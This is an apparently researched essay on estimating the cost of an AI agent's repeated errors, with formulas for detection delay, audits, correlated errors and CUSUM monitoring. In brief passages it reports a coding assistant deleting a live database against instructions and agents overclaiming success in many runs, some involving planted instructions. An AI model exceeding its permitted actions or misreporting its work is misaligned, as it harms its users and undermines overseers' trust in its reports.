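# Estimating the cost of an AI system's repeated errors before anyone notices

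## What has to be estimated, and why accuracy alone does not give it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can pay a refund or change a booking without human involvement. Because an agent applies the same instructions to every case, a single misread rule can produce the same mistake thousands of times before a person notices and stops it. Estimating the resulting loss is a problem for reliability engineering, which studies how often systems fail and what their failures cost. The estimate depends on the share of decisions that are wrong, how much work the system does, the cost of one mistake and how long it takes someone to intervene.

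Accuracy measures only the share of decisions that are right or wrong. Suppose two companies have refund agents that each handle 2,000 requests a day and get 99% of them right. The same bad update then raises both agents' share of wrong refunds from 1% to 5%. At $60 a refund, the extra wrong refunds cost about $107 at the company that withdraws the update after 32 minutes and $105,600 at the company that takes 22 days. Both agents had the same accuracy before and after the update, but the losses differ about a thousandfold because one company took longer to withdraw it.

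Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) measures what a system can do, not how dependably it works over a stated period. They add that when a company changes the model, the instructions or a connected tool, test results from the old configuration may no longer hold. A score of 99% from before an update is therefore weak evidence about the agent after it.

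Some experimental evidence also supports treating accuracy and reliability separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from three companies on two benchmarks, five times per task. They found that accuracy had improved greatly over two years, but overall reliability had improved only slightly. On the benchmark that simulates customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. That benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the result is better evidence about the kind of error to expect than about how often it will occur.

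### The basic formula

Call each action or decision by the system a step, and call it a wrong step if the system should not have taken it as it did. The error rate, p, is the share of steps that are wrong. A fault is a lasting cause, such as a bad update or a misread rule, that raises the error rate from p0 to p1 until someone removes it. The loss to expect from one fault before it ends is the exposure:

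exposure = (p1 − p0) × v × (D + R) × c

The volume, v, is the number of steps per day, and c is the cost of one wrong step. The detection delay, D, is the time from the start of the fault until someone responsible knows about it. The stopping time, R, is the time from then until the wrong steps stop.

A refund agent serves as the running example. All of its figures are invented.

| Quantity | Symbol | Refund agent |
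|---|---|---|
| Error rate before the fault | p0 | 1% |
| Error rate during the fault | p1 | 5% |
| Volume | v | 2,000 requests a day |
| Detection delay | D | 21 days |
| Stopping time | R | 1 day |
| Cost per wrong refund | c | $60 |
| Faults per year | | 4 |
| Cost of one human check | | $1.50 |

The fault adds four percentage points to the error rate, which means 80 extra wrong refunds a day, costing $4,800. Over 22 days, that comes to 1,760 extra wrong refunds and $105,600. Four such faults a year cost $422,400.

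The formula subtracts p0 because the agent would have made those errors anyway. At a p0 of 1%, it pays 20 wrong refunds a day with or without a fault, which costs $1,200 a day or $438,000 a year. During the 22 days, the company loses $132,000 on wrong refunds, but it would have lost $26,400 of that without the fault. Catching the fault sooner would not reduce that $26,400.

A yearly accuracy figure combines the two costs. If the four faults never overlap, the agent has a 5% error rate for 88 days a year and a 1% error rate for the rest, which averages just under 2%. An agent with no faults and a steady error rate of just under 2% would have the same accuracy and the same yearly loss. Faster detection could save up to $403,200 a year with the first agent, by shortening each of the four faults from 22 days to one, but it would save nothing with the second.

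Pan and colleagues complain that records of AI failures rarely include volume, the amount of use, so nobody can turn a count of failures into a rate. (Engineers also call the amount of use "exposure", which in the formula means expected loss.) They illustrate the problem with 479 disengagements, moments when a self-driving car left autonomous mode, which four companies reported from road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by disengagements per mile gives a different order from ranking them by raw counts.

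The definitions of D and R follow the practice of engineers who keep online services running. Google's guide *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) counts detection time until a person is informed, including any lag in the data. If a logging system takes five minutes to process its records, every alarm that depends on it comes five minutes later. Repair time ends when users have a working service again, even if the defect remains. For the refund agent, going back to last week's version ends R, whether or not anyone knows yet what was wrong with this week's.

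The formula has a close precedent in the same field. In *Know thy enemy*, another Google guide, Brown ranked the risks to a service by expected loss per year, which is the sum of mean time to detect and mean time to repair, multiplied by the number of failures in a year and the share of users affected. For the refund agent that is 22 days × 4 × 4%, or the equivalent of 3.52 days on which every refund is wrong. Multiplying by 2,000 requests a day and $60 again gives $422,400. Brown's version measures loss in time because, according to the conference slides of Brown (2018), engineers often find a cost in dollars hard to estimate but already have a yearly allowance of downtime.

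Brown also warns against mistaking a concrete number for a precise one, and recommends estimates that are likely to be right within an order of magnitude. This is sensible advice, especially for D, because if the company's guess of 21 days could as easily be 7 or 60, the exposure could range from $38,400 to $292,800.

The cost per wrong step, c, is an average, which can mislead badly when most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, as Pan and colleagues note is the case for agents. *Low stakes alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the condition under which an average is enough. In a low-stakes situation, no handful of decisions matters much, and what counts is average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to correct the system. Refunds of $60 meet this condition. Rabanser and colleagues report a case that does not, in which a coding assistant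 from the firm Replit deleted a company's live database against instructions. A short detection delay does not help in such a case, because the first wrong step does the damage.

### Why equal factors are not equal in practice

Halving any one factor halves the exposure. The loss falls to $52,800 if the fault adds two points to the error rate instead of four, if the agent handles 1,000 requests instead of 2,000, if the fault lasts 11 days instead of 22, or if a wrong refund costs $30 instead of $60. Duration is the sum of D and R, so halving D alone reduces the loss to $55,200, and halving R alone reduces it only to $103,200.

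But different people control each factor, with different trade-offs and limits. The people who build and test the agent can make a large rise in errors less likely, but they cannot choose p1, since it depends on what happens to break. The business controls the volume, v, and can halve it tomorrow by sending half the requests back to human staff, but it would then lose half the agent's benefit. It would lose less by restricting volume only while a new version is unproven. Sachto recommends releasing changes gradually over hours, days or weeks, so that a problem comes to light before it reaches every user.

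Detection delay depends on whoever monitors the agent and is limited by how fast evidence of wrong refunds arrives. Customers who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain. The engineers on call are responsible for stopping time, but in this example, stopping the agent the instant someone knows about the errors would save only $4,800 of the $105,600. The finance department can reduce c by capping the size of automatic refunds, but honest customers with large claims would then have to wait.

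A factor also becomes more expensive to reduce as it gets smaller. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, says that the cost of reliability tends to grow exponentially, and that a service ten times more reliable can be 100 times more expensive to run. Taylor offers this as a rule of thumb, without data. If it is even roughly right, the company should expect a second halving of the detection delay to cost more than the first.

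### Slips and faults

Suppose the bad update makes the agent read a 30-day return window as 90 days, and one request in 25 falls between the two limits. This misreading causes all 80 extra wrong refunds a day, and correcting that one rule stops them. The 20 a day that the agent was already getting wrong are unrelated slips, such as confusing two orders or misreading a photograph. Fixing one slip does not prevent the next, so D and R have no useful meaning for slips. Slips cost p0 × v × c for every day the agent runs.

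Accuracy does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or occasionally on all of them, but a consistency measure from Rabanser and colleagues does. They run each task several times, take the success rate s, and compute (2s − 1)², which is 1 when the outcome is always the same and 0 when the agent succeeds half the time. For example, two agents might both succeed 90% of the time. If one always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, its average consistency across tasks is 1. If the other fails one time in ten on every task, its average is 0.64. The first agent's failures probably have a cause that someone can find.

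In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of language models in a similar way. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the tendency to give the same wrong answer, and variance, the scatter among answers. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error due to variance. This suggests that slips will make up much of what goes wrong in long tasks. The experiments don't show how often faults arise in service, because they held each model fixed and many faults begin with a change. Bias also doesn't correspond exactly to faults. If an agent has misread a rule since its first day, the resulting errors are included in p0 and look like part of the normal running cost until somebody finds the cause.

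Field records can also hint at whether failures are independent slips or faults. If they are independent slips occurring at a steady rate, the variance of their monthly counts should roughly equal the mean. In the California data, Pan and colleagues found ratios of variance to mean close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox, but about 2 for Waymo and 3 for Pony AI. Faults would make failures cluster and raise the ratio, but so would a change in where the cars were driving, and the ratio alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

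### The lag between a fault and its detection

In *Error Detection Process*, Shin and Lee (1984) studied this lag in computer hardware. They objected that reliability analyses either assumed immediate detection or ignored the damage that late detection causes. They divided the lag into fault latency, the time from the appearance of a defect to the first error it causes, and error latency, the time from that error to its detection. D includes both. For the refund agent, fault latency is negligible, since a fault that causes 80 extra errors a day produces one about every 18 minutes.

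Shin and Lee built on earlier work by Bavuso and colleagues, who found that a significant proportion of faults escaped detection even after many repetitions of a process, and by Courtois and Shedletsky, who each named the delay in detection differently. In Shin and Lee's model, the chance that a computer delivers an unreliable result depends linearly on the share of errors its circuits catch at once, but exponentially on how long the remaining errors go undetected. They concluded that shortening this delay improves reliability more than catching more errors at once. However, the model assumes hardware faults and excludes design errors. A bad update to an AI agent is a design error, so the conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

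*Fault and Error Latency Under Real Workload* (Chillarege, 1986) simulated faults on activity data from a VAX 11/780 computer in normal use and claimed to be the first to measure the lag under real workload. *Measurement-Based Analysis of Multiple Errors and Near-Coincident Fault Discovery* (Mitra, Iyer and Sloan, 1988) studied how the lag can leave several errors in a machine's memory at once.

### Where a person can stand

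A human can check an agent's work before a step takes effect, watch the agent while it runs, or audit steps it has already taken. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, covers all three in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential, because an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe procedures where people's rights are at stake.

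Checking before the step, or prior approval, prevents the $60 cost of each wrong refund the reviewer catches. It works on both slips and faults. It costs $1.50 per request, or $3,000 a day for all 2,000, and whether it is worth that depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this kind of approval has let programmers widely use coding assistants that are far from reliable. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

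Someone who monitors the running agent watches alarms and totals instead of individual requests, and can halt the agent. This monitoring does little about slips, but it can shorten both D and R.

An audit of 100 past refunds costs $150. It can shorten D if it happens soon enough and the auditor recognizes the pattern, but it can't prevent losses from refunds already paid unless the company can reclaim the money. If the first audit after the bad update happens on day 21, the fault has already cost $100,800.

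## How losses build up until someone notices

The refund agent's detection delay of 21 days has so far been an assumption. A company can estimate the delay from how it learns about faults, which is usually through reports from the people affected or audits of past work. Reports and audits lead to different formulas, and growth in volume affects each formula differently.

### Reports from the people affected

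The report rate, r, is the chance that the person affected by a wrong step reports it. Let N be the expected number of wrong steps up to and including the first one reported. The count includes at least one wrong step. With probability 1 − r nobody reports that step, and we expect N more. So N = 1 + (1 − r)N, which gives N = 1/r.

Neither the error rate nor the volume appears in this result, because an agent that makes errors faster also produces the first report sooner. With r = 1%, the company should expect 100 extra wrong refunds by the time of the first report, at a cost of $6,000. The engineers then need a day to stop the agent, which pays another 80 wrong refunds in that time and loses another $4,800. In general:

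exposure = [1/r + (p1 − p0) × v × R] × c

Only the second part grows with volume:

| Requests per day | Time to first report | Loss by first report | Loss while stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 hours | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| 20,000 | 3 hours | $6,000 | $48,000 |
| 200,000 | 18 minutes | $6,000 | $480,000 |

At 2,000 requests a day, doubling the report rate saves $3,000 and halving the stopping time saves $2,400. At 20,000 requests a day, doubling the report rate still saves $3,000, but halving the stopping time saves $24,000. A company whose agent is taking on more work should therefore put more of its effort into stopping faults quickly.

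The figure of 100 wrong refunds is an average over many faults. Someone reports half of the faults within 69 wrong refunds, but one in 20 causes about 300 or more before anyone reports it.

Customers also need time to notice an error and report it. In *Groceries delivered by mistake*, an experiment on supermarket customers, the honest ones took 10.53 hours on average to report a product they should not have received. If refund customers took as long, the agent would pay 35 more wrong refunds at 2,000 requests a day and 351 more at 20,000. Losses from this delay grow with volume, as do losses from stopping time.

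A bigger difficulty is that one report is weak evidence of a fault. The agent makes 20 ordinary errors a day, so at r = 1% a report arrives every five days on average even when nothing has changed. During the fault it makes 100 errors a day, and reports arrive about daily. If the company waits for five reports before it investigates, the fault runs for another five days on average, and the company loses $24,000 on 400 extra wrong refunds. Without a fault, five or more reports would arrive in only about one week in 70, so five in a week is a fairly reliable sign of a fault. At ten times the volume, though, ordinary errors alone would produce 14 reports a week, and the company would have to raise its threshold. Statistical alarms offer a more systematic way to set that threshold.

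### Why overpaid customers stay silent

A report rate of 1% may also be too optimistic when the error benefits the customer. In *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013), diners who paid in cash received either 10 or 40 shekels too much in change (about $3 or $12). Diners at 128 of 192 tables kept the money. Repeat customers returned it much more often than one-time customers. According to *A field experiment on dishonesty* (2021), diners in the same experiment returned the larger sum more often than the smaller one.

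A third of the tables returned the money, which would be an excellent report rate for a refund agent. But those diners had the extra cash in front of them and could see it was a mistake. A customer who asks for a refund 60 days after a purchase, and gets it, probably doesn't know the limit was 30 days. If only one such customer in 2,000 speaks up, the first report is expected to come after 25 days and $120,000 in losses.

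The company would notice the opposite fault much sooner. If the agent misread the 30-day window as 10 days, it would refuse valid claims, and perhaps one refused customer in five would complain. The first complaint would then come, on average, after five wrong refusals. Customer reports are therefore better at revealing errors that hurt customers than errors that hurt only the company.

Some reports also never reach anyone who can act. *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025) reports that 43% of social media complaints get no response, up from 32% in 2022. If the refund company lost 43% of its reports, the effective report rate would fall from 1% to 0.57%, and the expected number of wrong refunds by the first useful report would rise from 100 to 175.

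An agent's own account of its work is no substitute for checking that work. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with and without added hazards, such as tool failures and planted instructions. On average, the models overclaimed success in 27.4% of runs without the hazards and 61.4% of runs with all of them combined. In most runs that ended in the wrong state, the model reported success.

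### Periodic audits

Now suppose that nobody reports anything and staff audit past refunds every T days. Each audit has a catch rate, q, the chance that it finds the fault. A fault can begin at any point between two audits, so the next audit is T/2 days away on average. If that audit misses the fault, the company waits another T days. By the same reasoning as for reports, the expected number of audits up to the first success is 1/q, of which (1 − q)/q are misses. This gives:

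D = T/2 + T × (1 − q)/q

With an audit every 28 days and a catch rate of 80%, D is 14 + 7 = 21 days, the figure in the running example. Other schedules give these exposures per fault, including the day it takes to stop the agent:

| Audit interval | q = 50% | q = 80% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | $206,400 | $105,600 | $72,000 |
| 7 days | $55,200 | $30,000 | $21,600 |
| 1 day | $12,000 | $8,400 | $7,200 |

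Losses are smaller with a weekly audit that misses half of all faults than with a perfect audit every four weeks. Frequency matters so much because even a perfect auditor finds nothing between audits.

The catch rate depends partly on sample size. The fault adds four wrong refunds per 100, so a random sample of 40 contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.96^40, or about 80%. A sample of 100 raises this to 98%. At $1.50 per check, the 60 extra checks cost $90 per audit, shorten D to about 14.5 days and save about $31,000 per fault. These figures assume the auditor draws the sample from the last few days. A sample spread over the previous four weeks would contain very few refunds from a fault that began on Tuesday. The auditor must also recognize that one wrong refund is part of a pattern.

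The formula assumes that each audit's chance of catching a fault is independent of earlier audits, which may be wrong. An auditor who has also misread the return window will pass the same wrong refunds every month. If a catch rate of 80% means that auditors recognize four kinds of fault in five and never the fifth, D has no upper limit, even though the first audit still catches 80% of faults. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether to authorize an AI system, recommends assuming the worst about such dependence until there is evidence against it. If two checks each miss 20% of faults, the share missed by both is 4% if the checks are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 20% if they are not.

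Calendar audits also lack the main advantage of reports, because the loss from a fixed delay grows with volume. At ten times the volume, a 21-day delay costs $1,008,000 instead of $100,800. To hold the loss constant, the company has to audit after a fixed number of requests. If it audits every 28 days at 2,000 requests a day, that number is 56,000, so at 20,000 requests a day it has to audit every 2.8 days.

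Most companies will have both reports and audits. In the running example, an audit finds the fault after an average of 1,680 extra wrong refunds. Customer reports would reveal it sooner, on average, if more than one in 1,680 overpaid customers came forward.

### Errors with a shared cause

Both formulas give averages, and actual losses can lie far from the average when errors share a cause. To see how far, score each of n steps as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each score has variance p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, their covariance is ρp(1 − p), and there are n(n − 1) such terms. Adding them all up gives:

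variance of the error count = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

An AI system that processes 10,000 refunds in five days with a 1% error rate will get 100 wrong on average, however correlated the errors are. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every five-day period has between 70 and 130 wrong refunds. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315. Since the count can't fall below zero, a spread that wide means many periods with few errors and a few periods with very many. For example, 10 periods in 11 might have no wrong refunds while the eleventh has about 1,090.

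A correlation below 0.1 can still matter, because the formula multiplies it by n − 1. The refund agent has an error rate of 5% on 88 days of the year and 1% on the rest. If no fault starts or ends between two refunds in the same five-day period, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.015. The standard deviation of the five-day error count is nevertheless 172, compared with 14 for independent errors with the same yearly average.

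Survey statisticians call the expression in square brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent steps that would provide as much information as the n correlated ones. For 10,000 refunds at ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 10. It never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how many refunds the agent handles, so higher volume doesn't average the errors out.

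The same correction applies to tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it for safety tests whose prompts come from a few templates, where counting prompts overstates the evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) made a similar point about benchmarks that ask several questions about each passage of text.

### Copies of a model compared with a staff of clerks

A hundred clerks who process refunds learn the policy separately and misread it in different ways, so one clerk's misreading affects about 1% of the refunds. A hundred copies of an agent have the same model, instructions and tools, and an update changes all of them at once. A misprint in the clerks' manual could also mislead all of them, but some would probably remember the old rule and ask about it.

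Experiments confirm that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents on the same questions, usually 64 times each, and measured how strongly two runs on one question correlate. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. It was lowest on the hardest tasks, which fits the finding by Hägele and colleagues that errors scatter more in long tasks. It was higher for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4o at every level of difficulty, so although GPT-5 failed less often, its outcomes depended more on the task and less on luck.

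Repeated failures often match in content as well. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models followed colored paths through an image and listed eight colors in order. When two runs of one model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), when a small model that reads text from images misread the same piece of text twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% in a control with independent errors. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that wrong answers became more concentrated as models grew larger. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor way to check its answer.

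These correlations describe what happens when the same case comes up again, so none of them is the ρ of the variance formula, which compares different requests. But many refund requests resemble each other, and that is enough to raise the variance. Suppose the 10,000 requests fall into 25 groups of 400 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups. The standard deviation of the error count is then about 141 instead of 10.

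Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

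In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the effective sample size of a panel of nine models from seven families that classified 1,000 pairs of sentences. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten other models used as judges, which made their votes equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

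Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Counting agreement on correct answers can inflate these correlations. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) compares the variance of five models' combined votes, 1.17, with the 0.38 expected if the votes were independent, and infers a correlation of 0.52. Five perfect models would also vote alike on every package, so the figure reflects shared knowledge as well as shared error. Kohli avoids this by correlating only the errors.

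Fewer studies compare models with people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites earlier research in which the typical correlation for human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli estimates that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5, but had to treat the human annotators as interchangeable. In the coordination games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models' choices were more alike than people's even when there was no reward for agreement, and people did much better than models when the reward was for choosing differently. Human errors are correlated too, so the difference between the clerks and the copies is one of degree.

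Philosophers and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decisions depend on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that it is less harmful than critics suppose, and that a quick analogy with crop failure proves little. They consider whether monoculture shuts the same people out everywhere, limits people's agency or wastes information. They may be right on all three points, but the variance formula still applies because it concerns how much one company loses in a bad week.

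### Where the mean misleads

Two agents can have the same mean number of errors and the same correlation but very different worst cases. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.1, one period in 11 had about 1,090 wrong refunds, which cost $65,400. Another agent could get 0.9% of refunds wrong in ordinary periods but have a one-in-a-thousand chance each period of getting all 10,000 wrong. It would have the same mean of 100 errors and the same correlation, but its worst period would cost $600,000 and happen about once every 14 years.

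Some evidence suggests that pairwise correlations understate how often models all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models in a pool failed on the same 5.2% of math problems, while a statistical model fitted to pairwise failures predicted 2.6%. The estimate depends on only 17 problems, and the effect vanished on a multiple-choice science test.

A rare large loss matters most to a company that cannot survive it. Four faults a year at $105,600 each have about the same expected cost as a 1% yearly chance of losing $42 million. A company with $5 million in capital can pay for the four faults, but the $42 million loss would bankrupt it, and its average cost over many years would no longer matter. The trading firm Knight Capital nearly exhausted its capital in 2012 when it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Insurers have a similar worry about faults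 that hit many customers at once.

Harm that nobody can undo needs separate treatment, because in an average, many good days can offset a large harm. Srivastava objects to turning such harms into numbers and averaging them, and suggests estimating the chance that harm reaches a stated level. If the refund agent sometimes reveals one customer's account data to another, the company can estimate how often that happens without assigning a value to each disclosure.

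When a few delays are very long, even the mean delay is hard to estimate. Suppose 19 faults in 20 take one day to detect and the other takes 401 days. The mean delay is 21 days, as before, and the expected loss per fault is still $105,600. But a company that has had ten faults has a 60% chance of having had no slow ones, and its records would show a delay of one day and a loss of $9,600 per fault. In more extreme distributions the mean does not exist, and the average of past delays keeps jumping upward however long the company collects data.

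### Measures of the tail

Finance has two standard measures of the worst outcomes. Value at risk at 95% is the smallest amount that losses stay within at least 95% of the time. Expected shortfall at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Value at risk is easy to explain and to check against records, since losses should exceed the 95% figure about one time in 20. However, it doesn't measure how large those losses are. For the company with the long-tailed delays, value at risk per fault is $9,600 at 95% and $1,929,600 at 96%. It can also make risks look worse combined than they do separately. If two independent agents each have a 4% chance of losing $1 million, value at risk at 95% is zero for each. The chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, which is above 5%, so value at risk for the pair is $1 million.

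Expected shortfall corrects both defects. At 95%, it is $1,929,600 for the slow faults and $800,000 for each of the two agents. For the pair it is about $1.03 million, which is less than the sum, as it should be when risks are independent. But it depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. At four faults a year, the company sees one from the worst 5% every five years, and would need 50 years to collect ten to average. Expected shortfall also doesn't exist if delays are so long-tailed that they have no mean.

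Srivastava accepts these measures only where a defensible loss distribution exists, and otherwise asks for a stressed loss, meaning the loss in a specified severe but plausible scenario. For example, an update might make the agent pay every refund twice over a three-day weekend, which would cost $360,000. The company can consider whether it could bear that loss without estimating its probability. Srivastava also wants scenarios in which the monitoring itself fails. But without a probability, the company cannot tell from a scenario how much prevention is worth, and people can only write down scenarios they have imagined.

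Expected loss remains the right basis for a budget. Expected losses can be added together whether or not the risks are independent, which is not true of either tail measure, and they can be compared directly with the yearly cost of audits. But a company that could not survive one bad fault should first decide how large a loss it can bear, then use expected loss to choose among the arrangements that keep it within that limit.

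### The framework of Srivastava and Sah

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a different formula for the expected loss per decision:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability of a failure. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure becomes harm, given an automation level A between 0 and 1. E[S | H] is the expected severity of that harm. The formula assumes that harm follows only from failures and that the automation level does not affect how often the system fails.

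Its main use is to separate the effect of a model's quality from the effect of the controls around it. In an example invented by Srivastava and Sah, a lender's system decides 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harm costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures become harm, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, the share falls to 15% and the loss to $225,000. If the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender gains $950,000 a month without improving the model. This result depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures, which Srivastava and Sah do not test.

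The formula has no explicit term for volume or elapsed time. During the fault, the refund agent's expected loss is 5% × 1 × $60, or $3 per request, compared with $0.60 before the fault. The exposure of $105,600 is the $2.40 difference multiplied by the 44,000 requests the agent handles in 22 days. Srivastava and Sah multiply by volume in the lending example but not in the formula itself.

Detection speed enters the estimate through A, but it doesn't always change the result. A is the highest of three scores, for the system's authority to decide, the difficulty of overriding it and the slowness of detection. An agent that pays refunds without approval scores 1, the maximum, on authority, so A is 1 however fast the company detects errors. Cutting the detection delay from 21 days to one hour would not change the estimated loss. The paper notes that an agent's failures may compound before detection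 and increase severity, but it gives no way to calculate by how much.

They also apply the formula to Knight Capital. They infer that P(F) was about 0.98 per deployment from the $440 million loss, a probability of harm of 0.9 and an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million. This does not follow, because the left side of the formula is an average over many deployments, and $440 million is the loss from one deployment that failed. If only one deployment in 1,000 had failed in this way, that failure could still have cost $440 million.

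The calculation divides the loss by a guess at the largest possible loss. A guess of $1 billion would give a P(F) of 0.49, and a guess of $400 million would give 1.22, which is impossible for a probability. Estimating P(F) would require knowing how many similar deployments the firm had made and how many had failed. Srivastava and Sah call for such denominators in future research. Their estimates of what better controls would have saved all start from the same calculation, so they are not evidence about Knight Capital either.

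*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to including time. Its formula multiplies the probability of failure by the value at risk, the system's authority to act and the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. The last factor stands in for volume and delay. But the result can exceed the total value at risk, since 100 further steps multiply the loss by 100 even if the first few emptied the account. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what to reduce than for estimating losses.

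In *R-BED*, Srivastava drops the assumption that automation and failure are unrelated, and says that users of the formula must disclose heavy tails, shared causes and underreporting. He also adds a factor for monitoring, which reduces the probability of harm by the fraction d × t × k, where d is the chance of detecting a failure, t the chance of then acting in time, and k the chance of then containing it. Detection therefore has no effect if t is zero. With values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 for d, t and k, the probability of harm falls by about 40%.

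This factor suits a single failure that someone either stops or doesn't, such as one large payment held for approval. It assumes that containment comes before the harm and prevents all of it. A repeated error breaks both assumptions, because the harm begins with the first wrong step and grows until the last. When the engineers stop the refund agent at the end of day 22, they prevent further losses, but the company has already paid out the $105,600.

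## How fast an automatic monitor can detect a rise in errors

A company that waits for five complaints before investigating its refund agent is using a crude statistical alarm. A better alarm updates after each checked refund, whether right or wrong, and goes off once there is strong enough evidence that the error rate has risen. Statisticians call this sequential detection. The theory gives a rule for when to raise the alarm and an estimate of the shortest delay any rule can achieve.

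### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a person or a program checks refunds one at a time. A wrong refund is five times as likely at an error rate of 5% as at 1%, and a correct one is 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, times as likely. Multiplying these factors for all the refunds checked so far gives how many times as likely those results are at 5% as at 1%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each wrong refund adds ln 5, or 1.609, to a running sum, and each correct refund subtracts 0.041.

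Abraham Wald used sums of this kind in the 1940s to choose between two hypotheses. His test stops when the sum crosses an upper or a lower threshold, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, note that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average. But Wald's test assumes that one hypothesis is true throughout, while a monitor has to detect a switch from one to the other. If the company checked every refund for 30 normal days, the sum would fall to about −1,480. If a fault then began, the sum would take 18 days just to return to zero.

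The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score of the checked item)

The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold, h. In normal operation the sum loses 0.025 per refund on average, so it keeps returning to zero. During the fault it gains an average of 0.041 per refund. The sum tends to rise whenever more than one refund in 40, or 2.5%, is wrong. With h at 9.21, six wrong refunds in a row would set off the alarm, and so would a longer stretch with an error rate well above 2.5%.

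*Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) credits Reynolds and Stoumbos with the method for choosing thresholds for pass/fail items. The first major use in the field was in surgery, where Steiner and colleagues tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved from an acceptable baseline.

### Lorden's bound

Any monitor that runs for long enough will eventually sound a false alarm. When nobody can say how likely a fault is to begin on a given day, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined, so statisticians use the mean time between false alarms instead, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden considered all monitors whose false alarms are at least γ checked items apart on average, and asked how short the mean delay could be in the worst case. His answer, counted in checked items,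 was:

delay ≥ about ln γ / K

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the error distributions before and during the fault. In plain words, it is the average amount of evidence that one checked item gives for the new error rate when the new rate is the true one. For right-or-wrong items:

K = p1 × ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

K is zero only if the two distributions are identical (*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, 2026), and it grows as p1 moves away from p0. For a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5%, K is 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413, which is also the CUSUM's average gain per checked refund during the fault. Keeping false alarms 10,000 checked refunds apart requires an alarm threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.21. At its average gain, the CUSUM reaches that threshold after about 223 checked refunds.

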